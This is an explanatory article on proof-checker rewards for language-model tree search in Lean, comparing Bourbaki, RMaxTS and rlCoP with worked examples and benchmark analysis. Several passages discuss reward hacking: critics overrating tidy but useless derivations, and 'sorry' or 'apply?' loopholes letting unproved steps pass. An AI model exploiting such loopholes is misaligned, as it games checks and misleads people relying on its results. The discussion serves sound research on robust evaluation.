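# Proof checkers as the reward in language-model tree search, without a learned critic

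## What do a proof checker, a tree search and a critic each do?

A proof assistant is a program that lets people write mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language and checks the proofs mechanically. Lean is a well-known example used by mathematicians and software engineers. In recent years, researchers have connected language models to proof assistants to find proofs automatically. The language model writes candidate steps, the proof assistant accepts or rejects them, and a search program selects which unfinished proof to extend next.

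That last decision needs a score because almost all the proofs the search program holds are unfinished. The score usually comes from a learned critic, a second model trained to judge unfinished proofs. The alternative is a checker reward, a score that depends only on what the proof assistant has accepted or rejected, such as the number of valid steps so far. How much information a checker reward can provide depends on what the proof assistant checks and at what point in the proof.

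### A short proof in Lean

The last three lines of the following proof adapt an example from Lean's documentation.

```
theorem demo (p q r : Prop) (hp : p) (hq : q) : (p ∧ q) ∨ (p ∧ r) := by
  have hpq : p ∧ q := And.intro hp hq
  apply Or.inl
  exact hpq
```

The opening line is the statement, which concerns three arbitrary propositions, p, q and r. The labels hp and hq name the assumptions that p holds and that q holds. The claim, written after the colon, is that either p and q both hold or p and r both hold (∧ means "and", ∨ means "or"). The word "by" opens a list of tactics. A tactic is one command in a formal proof that closes the current goal or turns it into new goals.

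A goal is a statement that still needs a proof, together with the assumptions available for proving it. *Tactic Proofs*, a chapter of Lean's reference manual, describes the proof state as an ordered list of goals. A tactic either fails, or succeeds and leaves zero or more further goals. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

The example starts with one goal, the whole claim. The "have" line introduces an intermediate statement, p ∧ q, under the name hpq. Lean treats it as a separate goal, and the expression after := closes that goal using the rule And.intro, which joins a proof of p and a proof of q into a proof of both. The main goal is unchanged, but hpq is now available as a fact. The line "apply Or.inl" uses the rule that an "or" statement holds whenever its left side holds, so the goal becomes p ∧ q. Finally, "exact hpq" supplies a fact that matches the goal exactly, which completes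 the proof.

A conjecture is an intermediate statement that the prover introduces inside a proof and must then prove. The conjecture in this example is optional, since the proof could omit the "have" line and end with "exact And.intro hp hq" instead. In a long proof, choosing the conjectures can take most of the effort.

Lean also has a placeholder for a missing proof, the word "sorry". Someone who had no proof of p ∧ q yet could write "have hpq : p ∧ q := sorry". According to *Tactics*, a chapter of Lean's introductory tutorial, "sorry" closes the current goal and triggers a warning. Users can therefore test whether a conjecture would be enough to finish the main proof before they try to prove the conjecture. But a file that uses "sorry" can run without errors even if it proves nothing.

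Lean's acceptance of a step shows that the step is legal, but not that it can lead to a complete proof. If the third line of the example were "exact hp", Lean would reject it, since hp is a proof of p and the goal is an "or" statement. If the line were instead "apply Or.inr", which picks the right side of the claim, Lean would accept it, and the new goal would be p ∧ r. But the theorem assumes nothing about r, so no sequence of tactics can close that goal.

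### The elaborator and the kernel

Two parts of Lean give these verdicts. One is the elaborator, which translates what the user wrote into Lean's much simpler core language. According to Lean's *Elaboration and Compilation*, running tactics is part of that translation. The tactics build a proof term, an object in the core language that records the whole argument. Every open goal corresponds to a gap in that term. If a tactic cannot make progress, the elaborator reports an error.

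The kernel is the small part of the proof assistant that makes the final check of a complete proof. Lean's reference manual describes it as doing nothing other than checking proof terms. Tactics can be large and complicated programs, and users can write their own, but the kernel checks the resulting term regardless of how it was produced. According to the manual, the worst a bug in a tactic can cause is a confusing error message, rather than an incorrect proof. The kernel can have bugs too, which is one reason the Lean project encourages independent re-implementations.

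A search program can get a result from the elaborator after every tactic, but the kernel normally checks the proof only after the elaborator has processed the whole theorem. Any partial credit for accepted steps therefore depends on the elaborator, while credit for a finished proof depends on the kernel.

Lean's elaborator turns both the placeholder "sorry" and incomplete proofs into an axiom named sorryAx, and the kernel can then accept a term that relies on it. Lean's guide to validating proofs recommends the command "#print axioms", which lists every axiom a theorem depends on. Before counting a proof as complete, a search program has to confirm that there are no errors and that the proof doesn't depend on sorryAx. Neither the elaborator nor the kernel can establish that the formal statement expresses what its author meant.

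### The language model as policy

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing an action in a given situation. In proof search, the policy is the language model that proposes tactics, conjectures or whole proofs. It receives the statement, often with the current goals, and produces a continuation. Because developers sample from the model with some randomness, the same goal can yield many different proposals.

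Xin, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*, distinguish two ways of using such a model. In stepwise generation, the model proposes one tactic, Lean runs it, and the model receives the new goals before proposing the next. The model always has the current goals, but it must communicate with Lean at every step. In whole-proof generation, the model writes the entire proof from the statement alone, and Lean then checks it. This takes less computation, but the model has to predict the goals that follow each tactic, and one wrong prediction can make the rest of the proof fail. Whole-proof sampling generates many proofs independently, without a tree, until one passes or the budget runs out.

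A tree lets later attempts reuse the good part of earlier ones. Its root is the theorem before any tactic has run. Every other node is a partial proof, and every edge is a tactic that Lean accepted. Rejected tactics never enter the tree, so Lean's elaborator removes many bad steps before any scoring. The remaining partial proofs are all legal, but some are promising and others are hopeless, such as the one that begins with "apply Or.inr".

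### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search is a method for growing such a tree a little at a time. It became known through games such as Go. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of its use with neural networks outside games, divides each round into four phases:

- **Selection.** Starting at the root, the program moves down from node to node, each time taking the child with the highest selection score, until it reaches a node to extend.
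- **Expansion.** The program adds new children to that node. In proof search, the policy proposes tactics and Lean runs them.
- **Evaluation.** The program assigns a value to each new node.
- **Backpropagation.** The program passes that value back up the path to the root, updating the total value and the visit count of each node on the way.

Proof-search methods differ mostly in how they evaluate a node. The classic version, which *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021) describes, plays random moves to the end of the game and records the result. Xin and colleagues instead have a language model write the rest of the proof from the selected node, which combines expansion and evaluation into one step. Other systems get the node's value from a learned critic or compute it from the proof assistant's verdicts.

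The selection score decides where the effort goes. Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, introduced the underlying rule in 2006. They borrowed it from the bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payoffs and must divide a limited number of plays among them. In the form that *Scaling Monte Carlo Tree Search on Intel Xeon Phi* (2015) uses, the score of a node is

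score = mean value + C × sqrt(ln(parent visits) / node visits)

The mean value is the total value that has passed through the node, divided by the node's number of visits. It favours nodes that have led to high values so far (exploitation). The square root favours nodes that the program has rarely visited (exploration). It shrinks each time the program visits the node and grows slightly each time the program visits a sibling instead. The constant C sets the balance between exploitation and exploration.

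For example, a parent might have 10 visits and two children. Child A has 6 visits and a mean value of 0.5, and child B has 3 visits and a mean of 0.4. With C = 1, A scores about 0.5 + 0.62 = 1.12, and B scores about 0.4 + 0.88 = 1.28. The program picks B, although A has the higher mean, because B has fewer visits. With C = 0.1, the scores are about 0.56 and 0.49, and the program picks A. The choice flips at roughly C = 0.39.

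The example also shows that the right value of C depends on the size of the rewards. Kocsis and Szepesvári assumed payoffs between 0 and 1. If a program gives a node one point for every accepted tactic, mean values can reach 10 or 20, and the exploration term has little effect unless someone rescales the reward or raises C.

Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that the probability of choosing a wrong action at the root falls to zero as the number of rounds grows. The proof assumes a limited depth and a fixed number of actions in each state. Proof search does not fit the second assumption, since a language model can always write one more tactic. Xin and colleagues therefore give every node an imaginary extra child, and choosing it means asking the model for another continuation from the same node. Proof search can also stop as soon as it finds one complete proof, whereas the aim in game playing is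 to find the best next move.

### Sparse reward

The simplest reward is 1 for a complete proof that the checker accepts and 0 for everything else. Xin and colleagues point out that this signal is accurate but extremely sparse, because only a few leaves in the tree have a nonzero reward.

A random game of Go ends with a winner, so every playout carries some information about the moves that led to it, whereas a random sequence of tactics almost always ends with an unfinished proof and a reward of 0. Kocsis and Szepesvári tested their method on artificial game trees in which every final position was a win, a loss or a draw. The number of rounds it needed to find the correct move grew roughly with the square root of the number of final positions, so it needed far fewer rounds than checking every position would.

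Until the search finds a complete proof, every total reward is 0, so every mean value in the selection formula is also 0. Only the exploration term remains, and among siblings it always favours the one with the fewest visits, so the program spreads its effort evenly over whatever the policy proposes. A program that needs only one proof of one theorem stops at its first reward of 1, so the 0-or-1 reward never guides its search. If Lean accepts ten different tactics at each goal and the only proof is eight tactics long, the program has to spread its effort over 100 million sequences. In practice, the policy's preferences do the most to narrow the search.

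### Learned critics

A learned critic is meant to fill this gap by scoring unfinished work. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the many designs used in mathematics, programming and other tasks. The two main kinds relevant here are value models, which estimate how likely a partial solution is to lead to a correct one, and process reward models, which score each step of a piece of reasoning. Some systems train neither and instead use a prompted critic, a general language model asked to score unfinished work without being trained for that task.

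In the small Lean example, Lean accepts both "apply Or.inl" and "apply Or.inr", so its acceptance alone cannot distinguish them. A good value model would assign a high value to the state after "apply Or.inl" and a value near zero to the state after "apply Or.inr". The case for using a critic is that it could provide this extra information.

Learned critics may not be reliable. Zimmer, Ji and colleagues (2025), whose system *Bourbaki* computes its search values from verified outcomes alone, describe them as common in current tree search but difficult to train effectively. A critic is also a model that makes errors, so its scores can be wrong.

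A value model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities of success match the observed rates. If it gives 0.7 to each of a thousand partial proofs, the search should complete about 700 of them. The observed rate depends on the policy and the number of attempts as well as the mathematics, so a value model that is well calibrated for one policy may underestimate a stronger policy's chances. A poorly calibrated critic can still rank nodes correctly. If it gives exactly half the true probability everywhere, the ranking by mean value stays the same, but the effect on the search is the same as doubling the exploration constant C. Errors that differ from node to node do more damage, because they can send the search down the wrong branch. A raw count of accepted tactics is not a prediction of success, so calibration applies to it only after someone has measured how often proofs with a given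 count succeed.

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. For example, a critic that had learned to score long, tidy derivations highly would do so even when they made no progress toward a proof. Search makes this worse, because a program that generates hundreds of candidates and keeps the highest-scoring ones will tend to collect those the critic overrates. Rewards from a proof checker can be hacked too, since a step can be legal without bringing the proof any closer to completion.

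Wei and colleagues distinguish rewards used in search from rewards used in training. A search reward directs the work on one problem without changing the model's parameters, whereas reinforcement learning uses the reward to update the parameters, which affects later problems. A loophole in a search reward therefore wastes part of the search budget for one theorem. If developers also train on that reward, the policy may learn to exploit the loophole on every problem.

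### Benchmarks and pass@k

Researchers compare provers on fixed collections of formal statements. Three of them recur throughout this literature:

- **miniF2F** contains high-school exercises and competition problems, including some from the International Mathematical Olympiad, with 244 problems for validation and 244 for testing.
- **ProofNet** draws 185 validation and 186 test problems from undergraduate textbooks in subjects such as analysis, algebra and topology.
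- **PutnamBench** formalises problems from the William Lowell Putnam competition for university students, and its Lean version had 658 problems when Zimmer and colleagues used it in 2025 (some earlier results refer to a version with 644).

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts produces a proof that the checker accepts. It depends on the number of attempts as well as the model's skill. If a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, it has about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts. In experiments by Xin and colleagues, whole-proof sampling with the same model solved 51.6% of the miniF2F test problems with 128 attempts each, 54.9% with 3,200, and 60.2% with 102,400. A pass rate is therefore nearly meaningless without its k, and comparing two methods at different values of k can easily mislead.

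Attempts are harder to count in tree search because it is not obvious what counts as one. The sample budget is the number of model generations allowed per problem, but researchers count it differently. For whole-proof sampling, Xin and colleagues count complete proofs. For their own tree search, they multiply the number of separate searches by the number of model generations in each. For best-first search, a simpler method that always extends the highest-scoring node, they multiply the number of searches, the expansions per search, and the tactics per expansion. One unit of budget can therefore be a full proof or a single tactic, even within the same results table.

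## How does counting accepted steps and conjectures steer a search?

With a 0-or-1 reward, a tree search for a single proof gets no guidance until it succeeds. Zimmer and colleagues designed Bourbaki to guide the search earlier by scoring each partial proof on its depth and on how many conjectures the policy has proved along the way.

The idea comes from how mathematicians work. When they face a hard theorem, they usually look for smaller statements that would make it easier to prove, and proving one is a sign of progress even while the main proof remains open. The method depends on this also being true when a language model chooses the statements and a program counts them.

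### Goals that the policy sets for itself

Researchers usually describe tactic search as a Markov decision process, a formal model of step-by-step choice with states, actions, a reward, and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and action. *Direct Optimization of Generators for Search in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) sets out the usual version for Lean, in which the states are proof states and the actions are tactics. A rejected tactic leads to a failure state, and a tactic that finishes the proof leads to a success state. The only reward is a 0 or 1 at the end.

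In a goal-conditioned decision process, both the policy and the reward depend on the current goal. Normally, someone supplies the goals in advance, but Zimmer and colleagues point out that nobody knows beforehand which intermediate statements will help prove a new theorem. In their self-generated goal-conditioned decision process, the policy creates goals as it works.

The state is the text of the proof so far. The goals form a stack, an ordered list with the theorem at the bottom and the newest conjecture on top. The policy always works on the top goal. An action can be any text at all, and Lean determines what kind of action it is. There are four cases:

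- The text is neither a valid tactic nor a valid conjecture. Nothing changes.
- The text is a valid conjecture. It goes on top of the stack.
- The text is a valid tactic that solves the top goal. The proof grows by that tactic, and the top goal leaves the stack.
- The text is a valid tactic that does not solve the top goal. The proof grows, and the stack stays the same.

The small theorem from the previous section, with the claim (p ∧ q) ∨ (p ∧ r), goes through all four if the policy makes one mistake on the way:

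| Policy's output | Lean's verdict | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `have hpq : p ∧ q` | valid conjecture | claim, p ∧ q |
| `exact And.intro hp hq` | valid tactic, solves the top goal | claim |
| `exact hp` | invalid | claim |
| `apply Or.inl` | valid tactic, top goal still open | claim |
| `exact hpq` | valid tactic, solves the top goal | empty |

This stack holds only conjectures, which are statements that the policy introduces explicitly, for example with "have". When a tactic splits a goal in two, Lean adds both halves to its own list of open goals, but neither goes on the stack.

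None of the four cases removes an unsolved goal, so if the policy introduces a false conjecture, it can't clear the stack from there, however many valid tactics it adds. The search can only recover by going back to a node before the conjecture, which is one reason to combine this process with a tree.

The policy's aim is to maximise the expected value of

sum over steps t of γ^t × (R(theorem) + λ × R(top goal))

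In the formal definition, R is 1 if the given goal is solved and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ is at most 1, and a value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The weight λ sets how much the top goal counts relative to the theorem. With λ = 0, only proving the theorem is rewarded, as with the sparse reward.

The value of λ affects which proofs score highest. Suppose each solved goal adds its reward once, at the step that solves it. Without the mistake, the proof in the table takes four steps. It earns λ at the second step and 1 + λ at the fourth, where the theorem is also the top goal. A shorter proof, "apply Or.inl" followed by "exact And.intro hp hq", earns 1 + λ in total, but at the second step. If the first step is t = 0 and γ is 0.9, the longer proof earns more whenever λ is above about 0.23. Without discounting, it earns more for any positive λ. The paper does not give the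 value of λ.

### How Bourbaki scores a node

Bourbaki looks for proofs with a variant of Monte Carlo tree search. In each round, the program selects the node with the highest selection score and samples up to 10 tactics or conjectures from the policy, stopping at the first one that passes the check. That output becomes a child of the selected node. If all 10 fail, the program never selects that node again. It also stops selecting any node that has 10 children.

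The new node receives a starting value that combines measures of depth with the number of solved conjectures. The program passes this value back to the root in the usual way, without playing the proof out to the end. The search ends when it finds a proof or reaches the maximum number of rounds, 512 in the main experiment.

The checks run through Pantograph, an interface that lets a program execute tactics in Lean, track the goals and return to earlier states. Zimmer and colleagues chose it because LeanDojo, an older interface, does not let a search create its own subgoals.

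Pantograph also affects what counts as a solved conjecture. Its lead author, Leni Aniva, explained in *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (2025), a thread that Jiang opened on the Lean community's chat forum, that Pantograph can check for a "sorry" as soon as a tactic finishes. Aniva's example introduced the false conjecture 1 = 0 and tried to close it with "apply?", a tactic that suggests ways to continue and can leave a hidden "sorry". Pantograph rejected the step. Without such a check, a false conjecture could earn the same credit as a true one.

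Bourbaki treats "apply?" and similar tactics as a special case because they return several suggestions instead of one definite proof state. When the policy proposes such a tactic, the plain base model writes the rest of the proof. Some of Bourbaki's proofs may therefore come partly from ordinary proof generation that is not guided by the scores.

The scores also differ from the formal objective, which has a 0-or-1 reward, a discount γ and a weight λ. The search instead adds up depth and conjecture counts, and its printed update rule contains neither γ nor λ. The paper doesn't give a formula for combining the two counts, their weights, or the value of the exploration constant C. Neither does *Bourbaki (7b)* (2025), a tutorial by one of the paper's authors, so anyone reproducing the system from these descriptions would have to guess them.

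The two counts carry different amounts of information. Depth presumably means the number of accepted steps from the root to the node. If so, all nodes on a given level of the tree have the same depth, so it can't distinguish a promising first step from a hopeless one. It mainly steers the search towards lines that are already long, because deeper nodes pass higher values back to the nodes above them.

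A solved conjecture is stronger evidence than an accepted step, since the policy had to complete a whole subproof. It shows that the conjecture follows from the available assumptions, but not that it helps prove the theorem. The count could therefore reward padding, such as that in one DeepSeek proof in Jiang's thread, which establishes the same three facts three times.

### A choice between two branches

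The same small theorem shows how the counts influence a decision. Since the real weights are unknown, suppose that each accepted step is worth 0.2 and each solved conjecture 0.15, and that introducing a conjecture counts as a step. The first four rounds might go as follows:

| Round | New node | Accepted steps | Solved conjectures | Starting value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B: `apply Or.inr`, from the root | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
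| 2 | A: `have hpq : p ∧ q`, from the root | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 3 | `exact And.intro hp hq`, below A | 2 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 4 | `apply Or.inl`, below the previous node | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |

The root now has 4 visits. Child A has 3 visits and a total value of 1.5, so its mean value is 0.5. Child B has 1 visit and a total value of 0.2. A's branch is one tactic away from a complete proof and B's is the dead end from the previous section, but both had the same value when the program created them.

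The standard selection formula, with the parent's visits inside the logarithm and the child's visits below the line, gives these scores:

| | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = 1 | 0.5 + 0.68 = 1.18 | 0.2 + 1.18 = 1.38 | B |
| C = 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.34 = 0.84 | 0.2 + 0.59 = 0.79 | A |

With the counts in the reward, the program chooses A when C is below about 0.60 and B when C is above it. With a 0-or-1 reward, it would choose B for every positive C.

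Suppose C is 1 and the program goes to B. The goal there is p ∧ r, and Lean accepts "apply And.intro", which splits it into p and r. The new node has two accepted steps and a value of 0.4. B's total rises to 0.6 over 2 visits, and the root now has 5 visits. A scores about 1.23 and B about 1.20, so the program returns to A after one round at B. But B's mean has risen from 0.2 to 0.3, although the branch can never lead to a proof. Lean would also accept "exact hp" for the first half of the split goal, which would raise the mean again.

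The formula printed in the paper by Zimmer and colleagues differs from the standard one by using the node's own visit count in both the numerator and the denominator, so the exploration bonus is C × sqrt(ln(node visits) / node visits). The logarithm of 1 is 0, so a node with one visit gets no bonus. With C = 1, the bonus is about 0.59 after two visits and 0.61 after three, then slowly declines. In the example after four rounds, A would score 1.11 and B 0.20. B's score would not change while the program worked elsewhere, so the program would not return to B as long as A's mean stayed above 0.2.

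In this example that would be lucky, because B is a dead end. If the better branch had started with the lower value, the program could have abandoned it after a single visit. The formula may be a misprint. The tutorial in *Bourbaki (7b)* uses separate counts for the parent and the child. A misplaced bracket puts the whole fraction inside the logarithm, but the surrounding explanation describes the standard rule. The tutorial covers the general algorithm, though, and doesn't establish which formula Bourbaki's code used.

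### Results on PutnamBench

Zimmer and colleagues tested Bourbaki with three policies, each a model with about 7 billion parameters. The first, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, was trained with a reward of 1 for each verified proof and 0 otherwise (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*). When they used this model alone, they ran it in the mode that writes a proof without first reasoning in words. They used the second, Kimina-7B, only in combination with the DeepSeek model. The third, STP, was trained on theorems it had proposed itself (Dong and Ma, 2025, *STP*).

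| Policy | Budget | Solved without Bourbaki | Solved with Bourbaki |
|---|---|---|---|
| STP | 64 | 6 of 644 | 7 of 644 |
| STP | 128 | 7 of 644 | 8 of 644 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 128 | 15 of 658 | 23 of 658 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-7B together | 512 | not given | 26 of 658 |

Solving 26 problems was a record for models of this size in July 2025. The previous best was 23, by DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which generated 1,024 whole proofs per problem. Zimmer and colleagues report that the 26 include some problems that the base models did not solve even with that larger budget. With STP, Bourbaki found a proof at a budget of 128 that STP alone finds only at 3,200.

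Later systems have solved many more of the benchmark's problems. *Hilbert* (2025), which describes a system that repeatedly splits theorems into smaller ones, reports solving 462 of 660. By August 2026, Aleph Prover had solved all 672 problems in the then-current version. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* reports an average of about 18 lemmas (separately proved intermediate statements) per proof. Intermediate statements are clearly useful on these problems, but that doesn't show that counting them is a good way to guide a search.

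### How much of the gain comes from the reward

The increase from 15 to 23 is the best evidence for Bourbaki, because both methods used the same policy and nominal budget. Chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The two methods must have disagreed on at least eight problems. If neither method were better, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and eight tosses all land the same way about once in 128 times. If Bourbaki gained ten problems and lost two, a split at least that uneven would still occur only about once in 26 times.

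The same reasoning gives little support to the other comparisons. Solving 26 problems instead of 23 is at best like three coin tosses landing the same way, which happens one time in four. The STP results each differ by a single problem, and the paper reports one of them inconsistently. Its table of small budgets lists 6 solved problems for STP at a budget of 64, but its main table lists 7. If 7 is right, Bourbaki solved no additional problems at that budget.

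A bigger difficulty is that the two budgets of 128 may not be comparable. The base model's budget is 128 complete proofs, while Bourbaki's appears to be 128 rounds of up to 10 tries each, or as many as 1,280 model outputs. With 1,024 outputs, the base model alone solves 23 problems, as many as Bourbaki solved, so in the worst case the extra outputs could account for the whole gain.

The true number of outputs is probably lower, because a round ends at the first accepted output, and a single tactic is much shorter than a proof. But some outputs may have contained more than one tactic. On one problem from the 2001 competition, Bourbaki produced 105 correct proofs at a budget of 128, compared with 36 from the base model. If every round added just one tactic, most of the 105 proofs would have to share nearly all their steps. It seems more likely that many outputs contained several tactics or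 the whole remainder of a proof. Comparing the number of tokens (the word fragments that a language model writes) would be much fairer. Ren and colleagues report an average of about 443 tokens per proof for the base model on miniF2F, but Zimmer and colleagues give no such figure for Bourbaki.

Another weakness of the 26-problem result is that it combines two models. Kimina-7B alone had solved 10 of 644 problems with 192 proofs each. If at least three of those were outside the 23 that the DeepSeek model had solved, running the two models separately would have solved at least 26 without tree search, using 1,216 whole proofs per problem. The paper doesn't report how many problems the two models solve between them. Bourbaki also solved 23 with the DeepSeek model alone at a budget of 128, so adding a second model and quadrupling the budget solved only three more.

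The baseline may also have been run under different conditions. The DeepSeek figures are identical to those published by Ren and colleagues, who used Lean 4.9.0 and left out incompatible problems, so they ran 649 of the 658. Bourbaki ran on Lean 4.20.1. This could have affected the comparison in either direction, since a proof that works in one version of Lean can fail in another. Rute (2025) reported in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* that two of the 7B model's PutnamBench proofs had passed only because of a fault in Lean linked to "apply?", so the baseline may be too high. Correcting for that would make Bourbaki look better.

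Zimmer and colleagues also list InternLM2.5-StepProver, a tree search with a learned critic, which solved 6 of 644 problems with a budget of about 4.9 million tactics per problem. Its policy was an older model, so the gap between 6 and 26 is almost no evidence about whether a checker reward is better than a critic.

Even if the whole gain from 15 to 23 is real, it doesn't show that the conjecture reward produced it. Unlike whole-proof sampling, Bourbaki reuses accepted steps in later attempts, has Lean check the work before the proof is finished, and lets the policy pursue conjectures as separate goals. Each of these could help without any reward for partial proofs. The paper has no ablation, an experiment that removes one component and keeps the rest. The simplest one would keep the tree, policy, and number of model outputs the same but set every starting value to 0. Two more runs, one counting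 only depth and the other only solved conjectures, would separate the two parts of the score. A fourth could replace both counts with a novelty reward, which gives credit for reaching new proof states.

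## What else can a checker say about an unfinished proof?

In August 2024, Xin and colleagues ran an experiment close to the ablation that the Bourbaki paper lacks. They compared a tree search with and without its reward for unfinished proofs, using the same model and the same number of generations. Their method, RMaxTS, rewards the search for reaching a proof state that is not yet in the tree, rather than for accepted steps or solved conjectures.

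A program can get other signals from a checker without training a critic. It can count the open goals, test whether a partial program passes verification, or look for a counterexample to a goal. None of these directly measures the distance to a complete proof.

### Cutting a proof at its first error

Xin and colleagues used a policy that writes whole proofs, while a search tree needs separate steps. They connected the two with a procedure they call truncate-and-resume:

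1. The program selects a node, and the policy writes the rest of the proof from there. The prompt contains the partial proof and a comment listing Lean's current goals.
2. Lean checks the result. If there are no errors, the search is over.
3. Otherwise, the program cuts the text at the first error and discards everything after it.
4. The program splits the remaining text into tactics and adds them to the tree as a chain below the selected node.

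One generation can therefore add many nodes, whereas game-playing programs usually add a single layer. The program also merges duplicates. In Lean, the tactic "left" has the same effect as "apply Or.inl", so both lead to the same node. The node stores both versions, and the program picks one at random when it builds the next prompt.

The search is guided only by a reward for novelty. A round receives a reward of 1 if it adds at least one new node and 0 otherwise, so a chain of ten new tactics earns the same as a single new tactic. The idea comes from RMax, a 2002 reinforcement-learning method in which an agent gives itself the maximum reward for reaching an unseen state.

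This reward measures how many unexplored states the policy can still reach from a node. In the theorem (p ∧ q) ∨ (p ∧ r), the dead end "apply Or.inr" gets a reward of 1 the first time, just as the correct step does. Splitting the new goal p ∧ r into p and r gets another 1. Once the policy has tried the few steps it can take there, further visits get nothing, whereas a reward for accepted steps would keep rewarding them.

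### Why the reward fades

At the start of a search, almost every generation reaches a new state. Later, the tree already contains most of the states the policy is likely to produce, so expanding the same node yields less and less reward. The standard selection formula averages rewards over all past visits, so it overrates branches that produced new states early but no longer do.

Xin and colleagues therefore give recent visits more weight. Each new visit to a node multiplies the weight of all its earlier visits by γ = 0.99:

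discounted mean = sum of (0.99^age × reward) / sum of (0.99^age)

Here, the age of a visit is the number of later visits to the same node. The denominator is the node's discounted visit count, which can never exceed 100. It also replaces the ordinary count in the exploration term:

score = discounted mean + sqrt(2 × ln(discounted visits to all siblings, including the node) / discounted visits to the node)

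Suppose two sibling branches have 200 visits each. The search found a new state on each of its first 100 visits to branch A and none since. In branch B, it has found new states at a steady rate of two every five visits.

| | Ordinary mean | Discounted mean |
|---|---|---|
| Branch A | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Branch B | 0.40 | about 0.40 |

The exploration terms are equal because the visit counts are equal, so the ordinary rule picks A and the discounted rule picks B. If A stays unproductive, the ordinary rule keeps picking it for another 38 rounds before switching. The discount depends only on a node's own visits, so a branch that the search has left keeps its last estimate until the search returns to it.

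### How much novelty helped

The ablation used the 244 test problems of miniF2F. A budget of 16 × 6,400 means 16 trees with 6,400 generations each. For plain sampling, it means the same total number of whole proofs. The ± figures are standard deviations over repeated runs, and the problem counts in the last column are calculated from the percentages.

| Method | 4 × 6,400 | 16 × 6,400 | Problems solved at 16 × 6,400 |
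|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-proof sampling | 58.4% ± 0.5 | 60.2% | 147 |
| Tree search without the novelty reward | 58.2% ± 0.3 | 61.1% | 149 |
| Novelty reward with ordinary averages | 58.6% ± 0.3 | 60.7% | 148 |
| Full method without Lean's goals in the prompt | 58.4% ± 0.3 | 61.1% | 149 |
| Full method | 59.6% ± 0.6 | 62.7% | 153 |

The gains are small. At the larger budget, the full method solved six more problems than sampling and four more than the same tree search without the reward. If the two searches disagreed only on those four problems, chance alone would produce a split that uneven one time in eight. The first four methods in the table differ by one or two problems, which is too little to rank them.

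The table gives no standard deviations for the larger budget. At the smaller budget, a typical run differs from the average by about one problem, or 0.41 points. The novelty reward added 1.4 points there, or between three and four problems, which is about twice the standard deviation expected for the difference between two such runs. The effect is probably real, but it depends on the discount, because novelty with ordinary averages did no better than sampling, within the noise.

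Other results in the paper support the same conclusion. At 16 × 6,400, the full method beat sampling by 1.6 to 2.5 points in all four combinations of two models and two prompt styles. At 3,200 generations, however, the main model scored 54.9% with sampling and 55.0% with the tree, so the search helps only when the budget is large. On ProofNet, at 4 × 6,400, the full method solved about ten more of the 371 problems than sampling did. About seven of those were in the validation half, which Xin and colleagues had also used in training the model.

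Two rows of the table are relevant to Bourbaki. Without the novelty reward, the tree did about as well as sampling, so reusing accepted steps was not enough by itself to improve the results, at least for this policy. Removing Lean's goals from the prompt lowered the score as much as removing the reward did, so part of the benefit of a checker comes from the text it gives the policy. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) deliberately gives up that benefit by keeping Lean's messages out of the prompt. Its search scores plans written in ordinary language by the share of attempts that compile.

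### Counting the goals that remain

A novelty reward looks at what the search has already seen. A count of open goals looks at what is left to prove, and it is an older idea. Kaliszyk, Urban and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning of Theorem Proving*, used it in rlCoP, a prover for first-order logic that has no language model. The prover builds a tree of cases and has to close every branch. Each open branch is a goal, and an unfinished proof gets the value

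value = 0.95^(number of open goals)

A finished proof has no open goals and a value of 1. One open goal gives 0.95, five give 0.77, and ten give 0.60. The value would be the probability of closing all the goals if each had a 95% chance of being closed within the limit, independently of the others. Kaliszyk and colleagues chose 0.95 by trying several values on a small scale, so it is a setting that worked well rather than a measured probability.

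The goal count was tested on 2,003 problems from the Mizar library of formal mathematics, with a limit of 200,000 inference steps per problem. A prover that chose its steps at random solved 434. Tree search with the goal count solved 770, and mlCoP, a conventional prover with a systematic search, solved 876. The increase from 434 to 770 is large, but it combines the effects of tree search and the goal count.

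The same experiments compared the count with a learned critic:

| Policy | Value from the goal count | Value from a learned critic |
|---|---|---|
| No learned policy | 770 | 856 |
| Learned policy | 1,087 | 1,235 |

The three figures with learning are the best of 20 rounds of training, and the system trained on its own attempts at these same problems. With the critic, it solved 86 more problems without a learned policy and 148 more with one. Learning the policy helped much more than learning the critic. Running the learned policy and critic also cut the speed from about 64,800 inference steps per second to 16,200, a slowdown that doesn't affect the results when the limit is on steps rather than time.

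The formula treats every goal as equally hard, so a step that replaces several easy goals with one hard goal looks like progress. For example, five goals that each have a 95% chance of success score 0.77, while a single goal with a 5% chance scores 0.95.

The small theorem shows this too. After "apply Or.inl" and "apply And.intro", two goals remain, p and q. The assumptions settle both immediately, and the state scores 0.90. On the other branch, "apply Or.inr", "apply And.intro" and "exact hp" leave a single goal, r. That state scores 0.95, although r does not follow from these assumptions.

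The value can just as easily fall after a useful step. *LeanTree* (2025), which describes a tool for splitting Lean proof states into separate goals, has an example in which each of two natural numbers can be zero or a successor. Considering every combination turns one goal into four, so the value drops from 0.95 to 0.81. But the proof may need this case split, and each of the four goals may be much easier than the original.

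Goals can also depend on each other. *NanoProof* (2026) gives the example of proving 2 ≤ 5 by transitivity, which leaves the goals 2 ≤ m and m ≤ 5 for a value m that the prover has not chosen yet. If the prover closes the first goal by choosing m = 6, the number of open goals falls from two to one, but the remaining goal, 6 ≤ 5, is false. The NanoProof system keeps such goals together in one node because a search cannot work on them independently. The formula in rlCoP cannot account for this dependence.

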